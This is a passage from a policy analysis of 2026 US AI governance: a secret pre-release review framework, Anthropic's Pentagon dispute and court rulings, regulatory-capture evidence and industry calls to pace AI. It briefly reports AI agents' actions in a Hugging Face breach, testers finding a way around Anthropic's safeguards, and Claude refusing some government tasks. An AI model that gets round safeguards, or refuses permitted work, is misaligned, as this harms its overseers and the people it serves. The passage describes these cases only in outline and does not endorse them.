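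On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other groups, from the left-leaning Public Citizen to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, wrote to Trump asking for the framework's release. They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some parts, but wanted it to publish the standards, requirements and structure. They warned that rules known only to the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture and disadvantage smaller and open-source labs.

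Protect Democracy had already requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August, and it sued on 1 September. The government released 132 pages that month, but they revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On 30 October it refused to release the rest. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list of the 60 pages it withheld. The framework was still unpublished in early November, three months after the agencies had finished it.

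The list still shows that the framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government is withholding it partly under an exemption for national security secrets, which applies only to properly classified information. That is hard to reconcile with an official's statement in August that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it afterwards, or the document may mix classified thresholds with ordinary procedure. If it mixes the two, officials could presumably black out the thresholds and release the rest, but they told Protect Democracy that they could not separate anything.

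When asked for records of the framework's legal basis, the government pointed to a 24 May draft of the executive order. The draft discusses agencies' powers, but it is more than two months older than the framework. The list includes no legal analysis of the finished version, though officials may have written one.

The other 28 records are messages to labs, nearly all of them emails, that name the trusted partners the government had cleared to use a covered model before its release. They begin on 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch, and continue until 17 September. The process therefore continued after the two cases in June, and officials were still clearing partners more than six weeks after they finished the framework.

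### The case for calling it licensing

A licensing system is de facto when no law requires a permit but companies in practice wait for officials' approval. Within weeks of the order, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the voluntary programme a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" in *What Should Be Done* (2026), and argued that even the administration did not know what a lab had to do to satisfy it.

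Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argued that no single step amounts to licensing, but that the administration now decides which standards the strongest models must meet, who can use them early and when the public gets them. In an October article for the legal site Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) pointed out that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers or who has access to its text.

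The directive to Anthropic did not strictly contradict the order's promise not to require licences, because BIS acted under a separate power that the order had left alone. Conner nevertheless treats it as a stark contradiction. The distinction would not reassure a lab, since a promise not to create one kind of restriction gives little protection if officials can achieve the same result with another.

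The label fits the events of June and July well. OpenAI wanted to launch, officials asked it to hold back, and it waited until they were satisfied. How well the label fits later releases depends on whether labs still wait for a signal from officials before going ahead. The emails about partners don't show whether they do, because clearing a partner such as a hospital to use a model early is a different decision from clearing its public release.

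Labs under review have less protection than the word "licensing" suggests. An applicant for an ordinary licence can usually read the criteria, and can often demand reasons for a refusal and appeal, but a lab has little of this protection. Officials could also change the seven pages at any time, and outsiders could not tell. The government's promise therefore does badly on two of the three tests for credibility, because others can hardly see a breach and the government can rewrite the terms alone.

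### Why a lab might comply

The government's strongest way to pressure an AI company is to order it to suspend a model, as it did with Anthropic. It gave Anthropic ninety minutes, which is too short for a company to get a court order, and a suspension hurts most when customers have already built the model into their work. Conner sees the directive as an implicit threat to every later model, and OpenAI agreed to its limited launch just two weeks after the directive.

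TechTarget, a technology publisher, doubts that review will be voluntary in practice for companies that sell to federal agencies or bid for their contracts. A lab may also need BIS for something else, as Tern does when it wants chips for its data centre abroad. Tern may then feel pressure to submit its next model for review, even if nobody mentions the chips.

Plans to sell shares to the public can make AI companies more vulnerable to government pressure. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, two leading AI companies were reportedly preparing to do this. Such a company would have to warn investors that an agency could shut off its main product in an afternoon, and it would badly want to avoid an actual shutdown.

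None of these levers depends on the framework being public or even written down. A secret, voluntary process can therefore bind a lab that fears what officials might do. But the lab has to guess what those officials want. If it guesses wrong, it may delay a harmless model, or test thoroughly for a danger they don't care about and neglect one they do.

### Why a lab might refuse

A lab could doubt that the threat is lawful. Before the directive, Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that courts would immediately frustrate any attempt to require permits without plausible statutory backing. A statute does authorize BIS to impose export controls, though using it against a model was new. Lawsuits are also slow, so a lab may prefer to comply for a month even if it could win in court after a year. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, another company, filed a complaint that described the directive,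 but BIS lifted the controls a week later.

Competition is a better reason for a lab to refuse review. According to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the framework covers certain models whose developers do not release their code. A lab that waits for review may therefore lose customers to open models that face none, including Chinese ones. If open models can do as much damage, the review harms the labs that cooperate more than it protects the public.

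The weakest part of the bargain is what a lab gets in return. Anthropic signed a testing agreement with one part of the Commerce Department in 2024, but this did not protect it from the directive that another part issued in 2026.

The threat to revoke Tern's licence became much less effective once officials might also revoke it over an unrelated dispute. Threatening to suspend labs is likewise less effective if officials also suspend labs that cooperate, so officials who want labs to volunteer should be especially careful not to punish those that do.

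When OpenAI agreed, it said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", according to *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk consultancy RANE. This suggests that OpenAI hoped not to repeat the concession. Its compliance in June is only weak evidence of what it would do after a year without another directive, or if a rival were about to overtake it.

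### Whether the rules need to be secret

Some of the secrecy is easy to defend. When BIS published its limits on chips, Nvidia designed a chip that scored just below one of them. A lab that knew the exact test and threshold could likewise train a model to score a little lower, without making it much less dangerous. Hackers might also learn from the details which abilities worry the NSA most.

The names of the trusted partners are sensitive too. A company with early access to a powerful hacking tool is an attractive target for thieves, and the government says it drew the partners from customer lists that labs supplied in confidence.

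These arguments do not apply to the whole framework. The order required only the benchmarking process to be classified. A spy would learn little from knowing how a developer applies, which agency tests its model, how long each stage lasts and whether a lab can contest the result, but a smaller lab would learn a great deal. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that smaller and open-source developers were largely left out of the August preview.

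Consulting the companies most likely to build a covered model is reasonable for a draft, but it doesn't justify keeping the final rules from everyone else. A smaller lab may cross the threshold next year, and would have to plan its launch without knowing about a delay that its larger rivals had already put in their schedules. The large labs also had a chance to comment on rules that may one day apply to their competitors.

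Secrecy about partners could also hide political favoritism. Conner imagines an administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and denying it to the Democrats. There is no evidence that this has happened, but under the present arrangement voters would not find out if it did. An inspector general or a congressional committee could check the list of partners without making it public.

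Outsiders learned far more about the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 than about any review the government has conducted. Within about six weeks of the breach, OpenAI had published a 37-page report on it, and two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, had published their own analysis based on about 1,300 records of what the AI agents did. This shows that some openness is possible in the industry, although OpenAI had invited the groups in and so set the terms.

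### Britain's version

The British government also relies on companies' consent to test models, and it began testing earlier. At a summit in November 2023, leading labs agreed to let governments test their models before release. Britain's AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, grew out of that summit. The institute is not a regulator and can't block a launch. The memoranda that Anthropic and OpenAI signed with the British government in 2025 are not legally binding either.

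Access to models came slowly when it depended only on the labs' consent. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading labs had still not given the institute early access to a model. Some complained that testing in one country after another would be impractical. Two months later, Anthropic let the institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and others followed.

After gaining access, government testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports in 2025 on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI changed its products in response. Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards after government testers found a general way around them. These are the companies' own accounts, and neither company had to give up a model to make the changes. The cases still suggest that a lab will act on a tester's advice when it trusts the tester's skill and has no reason to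 fear what the tester will do with the findings.

American officials can demand more, as OpenAI's delay showed, but a lab that fears a suspension has a reason to hide bad news from them. The British institute poses no such threat, but a lab can stop cooperating with it whenever testing becomes inconvenient, and the institute could do little in response beyond publicizing the refusal.

Britain's access may now depend on the US government as well as on the labs. The American order gives the US government 30 days with a covered model before the developer shares it with other trusted partners, so British testers might have to wait. Conner lists a more serious possibility as an open question: the framework may stop labs from sharing unreleased models with foreign governments at all. In that case, the framework, which the British public can't read, could prevent an American lab from keeping its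 promise to Britain even if the lab were willing.

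## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Officials usually ask labs for more caution than the labs would choose. But in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), Anthropic wanted to keep limits that officials wanted removed. The dispute is a rare documented case of a lab keeping a safety condition despite serious consequences, and of how the government responded.

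### The contract and its limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of the lawsuits that followed, sets out the undisputed facts.

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human decision. Anthropic could not see what officials typed into Claude or enforce the limits technically, so it might never have learned of a breach. Officials did not treat the limits as a danger at the time, and they gave the company Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

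In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, another Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording in all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic's chief executive explained the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). Officials can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary, but thought current models were too unreliable to control them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability,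 but it had not accepted.

According to DW, a Pentagon spokesman replied that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which was illegal, or in weapons that operated without human involvement. The two sides therefore seemed to want the same thing, but officials can change their minds and laws can change. Anthropic was asking the government to commit to its stated intention, while Hegseth thought the company was claiming a veto over the military.

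### The ultimatum

On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable". He then gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential.

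Amodei refused publicly on 26 February and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat in a memo, emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here." The email is hard to reconcile with a belief that the company was a likely saboteur, and makes more sense if the designation was partly a way to get better terms.

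Anthropic's refusal is much better evidence of commitment than a high score for disclosure, because the company knew that refusing would be expensive. But in the same month it dropped its promise to hold back models until adequate safeguards were ready, so a lab can evidently keep one safety promise while giving up another. Anthropic risked losing one group of customers by limiting military use, whereas holding back a model could have put it behind competitors in every market.

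### What the designation does to a business

A supply-chain-risk designation shuts a company out of defence work, directly and through other firms. Contractors cannot use Anthropic's models on defence contracts, according to MeriTalk. The Pentagon also cancelled its contracts with the company, as Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records, and gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

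The damage spread beyond defence. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

That is Anthropic's own forecast, made in a lawsuit, and a judge blocked most of the measures after a month. Government lawyers later cited reports that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. Still, the forecast shows why the threat is so powerful. If the Pentagon had simply stopped buying Claude, Anthropic would have lost at most the $200 million agreement. A lab that saw a one-in-ten chance of also losing $2 billion would face an expected loss of another $200 million.

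### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had made the designation under two separate laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. They reached opposite results.

| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 provision on national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
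| Why officials acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| When officials had to notify Anthropic | Before acting | Promptly afterwards |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Officials had accepted the usage limits for two years. They first raised the idea of a designation after the dispute became public, and acted the day after Amodei's statement. In their announcements, they attacked the company's "arrogance" and ideology. Lin also held that the law targets covert sabotage, not a supplier that openly insists on its terms, and that officials had not explained why milder measures would fail. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning contractors from all business with Anthropic.

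A month later, Judges Katsas and Rao of the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The 2018 Act covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users, and that a recent dispute over an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. On this view, officials excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Henderson dissented.

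Lin had found that similar incidents amounted to much less. When Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. In a conversation with a software vendor, an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the overseas operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

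The appeals court had been reluctant to second-guess the military in April, when it refused to suspend the designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the supply of AI during a war.

*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticised the September ruling for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to different threats. The phrase "any person" does support applying the 2018 Act to an American company. It is less clear that a restriction the supplier openly announced counts as manipulation, because the Act lists that word after sabotage, malicious functions and data theft.

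The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws. Lin's decision protects Anthropic's business with other agencies, but the company remains shut out of defence contracts. On 13 October it asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

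The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant it, because the court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, especially without a count of the requests the court denied.

### What OpenAI accepted

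OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. In OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company claims the same two limits as Anthropic and adds a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. It also claims stronger safeguards than Anthropic had. The passages it published show a more mixed picture:

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's agreement |
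|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even if legal | No deliberate surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Seeing a breach | Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts | OpenAI runs its own safety systems in the cloud, with cleared staff involved |
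| If the law changes | The limits stay the same | OpenAI says today's standards still apply |

The gap on surveillance is fairly small. On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording covering commercially acquired personal data, which was Amodei's main example. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

The gap on weapons is wider, because OpenAI's clause would not forbid a weapon that fires without human control if Pentagon policy allowed it. OpenAI replies that its models run only in the cloud, whereas a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device. It also says the contract holds the Pentagon to today's laws and policies, even if these later change. The published passages give a date for one Pentagon directive but contain no general clause to that effect, so outsiders have to trust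 the company on this point.

OpenAI accepted weaker wording in return for a better chance of detecting a breach. Anthropic's limits were clearer, but it had almost no way to check whether the Pentagon was following them. A lab that combined Anthropic's wording with OpenAI's monitoring would have a far more credible promise from the Pentagon than either company obtained.

Other labs will find it hard to get Anthropic's wording, because Hegseth's January order applies to all of the Pentagon's AI contracts. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every lab, and said that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk.

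### The government's case

Nobody in the litigation denies that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, and Lin said so. The harder question is whether it may also keep a supplier's product out of other companies' work. The government argues that it must do so because a contractor could build Claude into a system the Pentagon then depends on.

Michael also described a December 2025 meeting where, by his account, Anthropic said officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. A commander could not realistically wait for a company to respond. Anthropic has denied ever wanting a role in operational decisions.

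Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. This is the government's best argument, because officers might hesitate to rely on a model whose maker had objected to some of their possible missions, even if Anthropic never interfered with it.

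The argument about secret changes is weaker. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, but the undisputed evidence in the California case was that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government then argued instead that a future model might contain hidden flaws. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, and although a test could miss a well-hidden flaw, the government conceded that any lab's models carry this risk.

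OpenAI's agreement makes the security argument even harder to accept. OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety systems and can update them while the Pentagon is using its models, so it has more technical control than Anthropic had. Officials might answer that they trust OpenAI because it accepted their terms. In that case, the deciding issue was the company's attitude to the contract, not its power over the model.

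### The critics' case

Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that if Claude did not meet the government's needs, the government could simply choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) compares the dispute to the earlier tensions over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided in 2018 not to renew its work on Maven after staff protests, and the Pentagon turned to other suppliers without designating Google a security risk.

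Critics therefore see the designation as punishment for insisting on safety conditions. The appeals ruling gives labs more reason to worry than Lin's findings do. If officials acted because Anthropic criticised them in public, another lab could protect itself by staying quiet while keeping its limits. Staying quiet would not help if officials acted because of the refusal itself and could lawfully do so.

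The restrictions that Anthropic trained into Claude also counted against the company in the ruling. All the leading labs train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with biological weapons. A lab that wants defence work might now remove more of those refusals from its government models than it otherwise would, or avoid announcing new ones.

Contractors have reason to be cautious too. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision left contractors less certain about what counts as a supply-chain risk. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Hegseth had no power to order this, but if contractors did it voluntarily,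 a claim for breach of contract would not bring them back as customers.

### What other labs can learn from one case

The case shows that the government is willing to do much more than cancel a contract, and that at least one appeals court will allow it. Any lab negotiating with the Pentagon can now roughly estimate the consequences of refusing.

The dispute does not establish that fear made other labs concede. OpenAI signed on the day of Anthropic's deadline, but it says that it had been preparing its safeguards for classified work and that it wanted to calm the dispute. It might have accepted the same terms without any threat. Separating fear from ordinary commercial interest would require knowing what labs were prepared to accept before February 2026, and those negotiations were private.

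Anthropic's position was also unusual. The president disliked its politics, the dispute was largely public, and the country was at war by the time the appeals court first considered the case. A lab on better terms with the administration might have made the same refusal without being punished.

The dispute was about how customers may use a model, not how carefully a lab tests it. The Pentagon has its own reasons to want reliable models, so the case is poor evidence that officials would punish a lab for long safety tests. A lab might still expect trouble if the tests delayed something the military wanted.

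Employees, by contrast, press labs to keep their limits. Tom's Hardware reported that about 70 OpenAI employees signed an open letter of solidarity with Anthropic. Staff of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting the company. A lab that gives up its limits too easily may lose researchers who are harder to replace than a defence contract.

The government's need for the best models also limits how long it can refuse to work with a lab. In April 2026, weeks after Trump had promised never to do business with Anthropic again, White House officials were discussing ways to work with the company on its Mythos model. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had reportedly begun to deploy it. A lab without a model that officials badly want could not count on the government reconsidering so soon.

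## Evidence on delay, lobbying and favoured access

A lab that the government can easily do without may prefer to build relationships with the officials who decide its case, or to delay its own commitments until they settle their terms. Evidence of favouritism is mainly relevant to whether the government's promise is credible, because officials who reward their friends will not judge a firm by how carefully it tests its models. Evidence of delay helps in assessing the firm's promise. Both are hard to document, since companies rarely explain in public why they lobbied or waited.

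### How case-by-case decisions could lead to capture

The economist George Stigler gave the standard explanation of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). A favourable rule earns each producer a great deal and costs each member of the public very little, so the producers organise and the public does not. Suppose lax testing adds $50 million to a lab's profits and exposes 300 million people to a risk that each would pay 50 cents to avoid. The public loses $150 million in total, but each person has too little at stake to lobby for stricter testing.

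Bargaining with one firm at a time makes this worse. A lab that wins an exemption for itself keeps the whole benefit and gains ground on its rivals, whereas lobbying for a weaker general rule also benefits rivals who paid nothing towards it. Officials can also favour one firm and refuse another without announcing any change of policy.

In *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (1991), Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole attributed regulatory capture to information that regulators have and legislators lack. In their model, Congress relies on an agency to find out a firm's costs. The agency can't invent evidence but can hide what it finds, and the firm will reward it for doing so whenever the truth would bring tougher terms.

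Suppose an official learns that Tern has been hiding how cheaply it can run evaluations, as in the ratchet example. Tern could lose up to $20 million a year if she tells Congress, so it would pay almost that much to keep her quiet, perhaps by offering her a job later. Laffont and Tirole concluded that the best response is to reduce what firms can gain from a friendly official. Fixed terms would do that, because if every lab had to run three evaluations regardless of cost, Tern would gain nothing by hiding its costs. However, the terms would suit some labs badly.

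Officials who oversee AI depend heavily on AI companies for expertise. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that rapid innovation, concentrated resources and the industry's superior knowledge make AI unusually prone to regulatory capture. Policymakers who know how little they understand turn to the dominant companies for advice, and those companies have a stake in the advice they give.

### What counts as proof

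A company can get what it wants from a government without having captured it. In an 1892 letter, the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission could be made useful to the railways. Carpenter and Moss (2014) point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that the letter shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter predicted, although scholars have long quoted it as evidence that the railways captured their regulator.

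Their own standard is much stricter, and a regulation does not meet it merely by suiting an industry. Anyone who alleges capture should first give an account of the public interest that others could refute. They should then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended this shift and caused an appreciable part of it.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where regulation still does more good than harm, from strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a different one. An AI testing scheme that labs had weakened might therefore still be worth keeping.

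The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls this definition exceptionally demanding, since people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter and Moss concede that capture is not proven even in the American case that comes closest, airline regulation by the Civil Aeronautics Board. They accept that their standard may miss some real capture, because they think careless accusations are more common.

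By this standard, nobody has yet proved that AI companies captured American policy, though two cases show influence. Nvidia's chief executive lobbied for months before officials loosened the limits on chip sales to China. The change suited the industry, but people still disagree about whether these sales harm the public. Zuckerberg's drafting of the Accord shows intent and action, but the Accord did not replace a stricter rule.

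### Favouritism in tariff exemptions

The strongest statistical evidence on discretionary approvals comes from trade. From 2018 the first Trump administration put tariffs on most imports from China, and companies could apply to exempt particular products. The Office of the US Trade Representative decided every application without effective outside oversight. *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2024) examines 7,015 applications from publicly traded firms. Officials approved 14.6 per cent of them.

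They measured each firm's political ties in the 2016 election cycle by its lobbying spending and the donations of its political action committee, which passes employees' money to candidates. They scaled both to the firm's assets. The table shows the effect of an increase of one standard deviation, which is a measure of how much firms typically differ from the average.

| Increase in | Change in the chance of approval | From 14.6% to about |
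|---|---|---|
| Donations to Republicans | +3.94 points | 18.5% |
| Donations to Democrats | −3.40 points | 11.2% |
| Lobbying | +2.15 points | 16.8% |

Firms also did better if they hired lobbyists who had worked for the Trump administration or later did. An approval added about $51 million to the market value of the median firm.

The penalty for supporting Democrats is the most revealing result. Lobbying might help a firm honestly by giving officials information they lacked, but it is hard to see how a donation to the other party could make a firm's case less informative. Fotak and colleagues therefore interpret the pattern as an exchange of favours. Applications that met the official criteria also did better, so political considerations distorted the decisions but did not fully determine them.

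Donors differ from other firms in ways that might matter to officials. But the results held when Fotak and colleagues excluded certain states and industries, and when they looked only at cases where firms applied for the same product and got different answers. The sample covers only about an eighth of the 52,747 applications, however, and a Cato Institute research brief on the study acknowledges that the findings concern a single administration. Several earlier studies found that lobbying had little or no effect on trade policy.

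The study also doesn't prove capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. Firms made these donations about two years before the tariffs, so they can't have been trying to buy exemptions. Officials seem to have rewarded past loyalty, which is favouritism, but the industry didn't necessarily cause it. Such favouritism makes a government's promise to an AI lab less credible, because even a careful lab could lose a licence over a donation it made before anyone had thought of the licence.

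Evidence from a second programme is more encouraging. The Commerce Department handled the same administration's exemptions from steel and aluminium tariffs, under the oversight of an inspector general, and Fotak and colleagues found no link between donations and approvals. The programmes differed in other ways, so oversight may not fully explain the different results. But BIS is part of the same department, so an inspector general could also examine its AI licences.

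Publicity alone might not be enough to prevent favouritism, which continued even though the applications and decisions were public. Share prices rose less after an approval when the firm's ties and application had already made approval likely. This suggests that investors partly expected the favouritism.

### How AI companies seek influence

Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies steer officials towards some problems and away from others. Thirteen described direct advocacy, ten described influence over academic research, and nine described information management. The experts worried mainly that the industry would get no rules, weak rules, or rules that favoured some goals over others.

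These counts show how many experts had a channel in mind, not how much it changed any decision. The interviews also predate the deals of 2025 and 2026. Agenda-setting may matter less in a deal, where a company can ask directly for what it wants. Outside experts are least likely to witness such requests.

OpenAI's disclosed spending on federal lobbying grew from $260,000 in 2023 to about $3 million in 2025, and Anthropic's reached a similar level. Political contributions have been much larger. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state AI laws, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million that year to MAGA Inc., which supports President Trump. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs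 candidates who favour AI safeguards.

The tariff study raises the question of whether these sums buy favourable treatment. In June 2026 officials put export controls on two of Anthropic's models but only asked OpenAI to limit a launch. Favouritism could explain the difference, but so could an honest belief that Anthropic's models were more dangerous. Two cases are too few to tell which explanation is right. Fotak and colleagues could compare thousands of tariff decisions, including refusals, but the government has kept even its framework for reviewing AI models secret.

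Companies may also lobby against what their leaders say. In *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026), Alex Bores, a New York legislator, complained of a "long history of tech companies messaging one thing" and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Bores has a stake in this dispute, because Leading the Future has campaigned against him. But Brockman did help fund that campaign, and he later co-wrote OpenAI's call for limits on AI. These positions are compatible if he wants national or international rules and objects only to state laws, which will become clear from the bills he supports.

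### Three reasons to wait

A lab that puts off a costly safety measure may expect officials to soften their terms. It may not know what the terms require, in which case waiting has the option value described earlier. Or it may be willing to act but fear that its rivals will overtake it. A lab can have all three reasons at once, but they predict different behaviour:

| Reason for waiting | What should get the lab to act | What should make little difference |
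|---|---|---|
| Easier terms | A deadline that officials refuse to move | Clearer guidance |
| Clarity | Detailed standards, even strict ones | Promises from rivals |
| Fear of losing the race | Limits on rivals that the lab can verify | Extra time to comply |

The lab's stated reason is a poor guide to its motive, because saying that it needs clear rules or can't slow down alone sounds better than admitting that it expects a better offer.

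### Calls to slow down together

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. They said that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

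Fear of losing the race is therefore the stated reason, and it fits the race models. But the letter committed no company to anything. In its endorsement, which thezvi quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future" and looked to the US government to lead the work. A company hoping for easier terms could endorse that, since an international effort may take years.

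One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he would like labs to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Whether a lab does so seems to be a good test of whether only its rivals are holding it back, because design work costs little and doesn't slow the lab down. A lab that would rather not have limits has a reason to leave the work to officials.

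Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), is more informative because he separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it would do only with others. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, whatever its rivals did. Limits on the pace of progress would require the other companies in democratic countries to join, and a further step would require agreement with authoritarian governments.

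We would expect this division if labs feared losing the race. Evaluators cost money and may expose embarrassing facts, but they reduce a lab's lead only a little, whereas slowing down could reduce it a lot. Amodei also wrote that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support, which is a problem of unclear law. Officials could easily test whether this is what stops the labs by stating in writing which joint limits would be lawful. If the labs still agreed on none, something other than legal doubt would be stopping them.

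In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. A lab could pass each limit only after showing it had adequate safeguards. They argued that without shared limits, careful labs would fall behind. But Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

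OpenAI offered a measure, a score for how well a model predicts text, and published its own results, which partly meets Schulman's test. A limit low enough to hold back OpenAI's next model would be a harder test. If OpenAI accepted such a limit once its rivals had verifiably done so, fear of falling behind them would be the best explanation for its earlier delay. If it still objected to the limit, it was probably looking for easier terms.

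The US government has made both outcomes unlikely for now. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States could not pause because China would not. While the government holds that position, a company risks very little by offering to slow down if everyone else does. Such offers may be sincere, but no company has had to honour one.

### Europe's postponed deadline

The European Union's AI Act is a general rule rather than a deal, but companies had similar reasons to wait for it. Its duties for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants and assessing credit, were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year delay. A European Commission spokesman replied that "there is no stop the clock", but four months later the Commission proposed a delay.

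The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline, and moved the date for most of these uses to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. A company that had believed the spokesman and prepared on time was ready sixteen months early, while one that had done nothing saved the money. As in Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example, once many companies were unprepared, postponing the duties looked better than enforcing them, and companies will remember this when the next deadline approaches.

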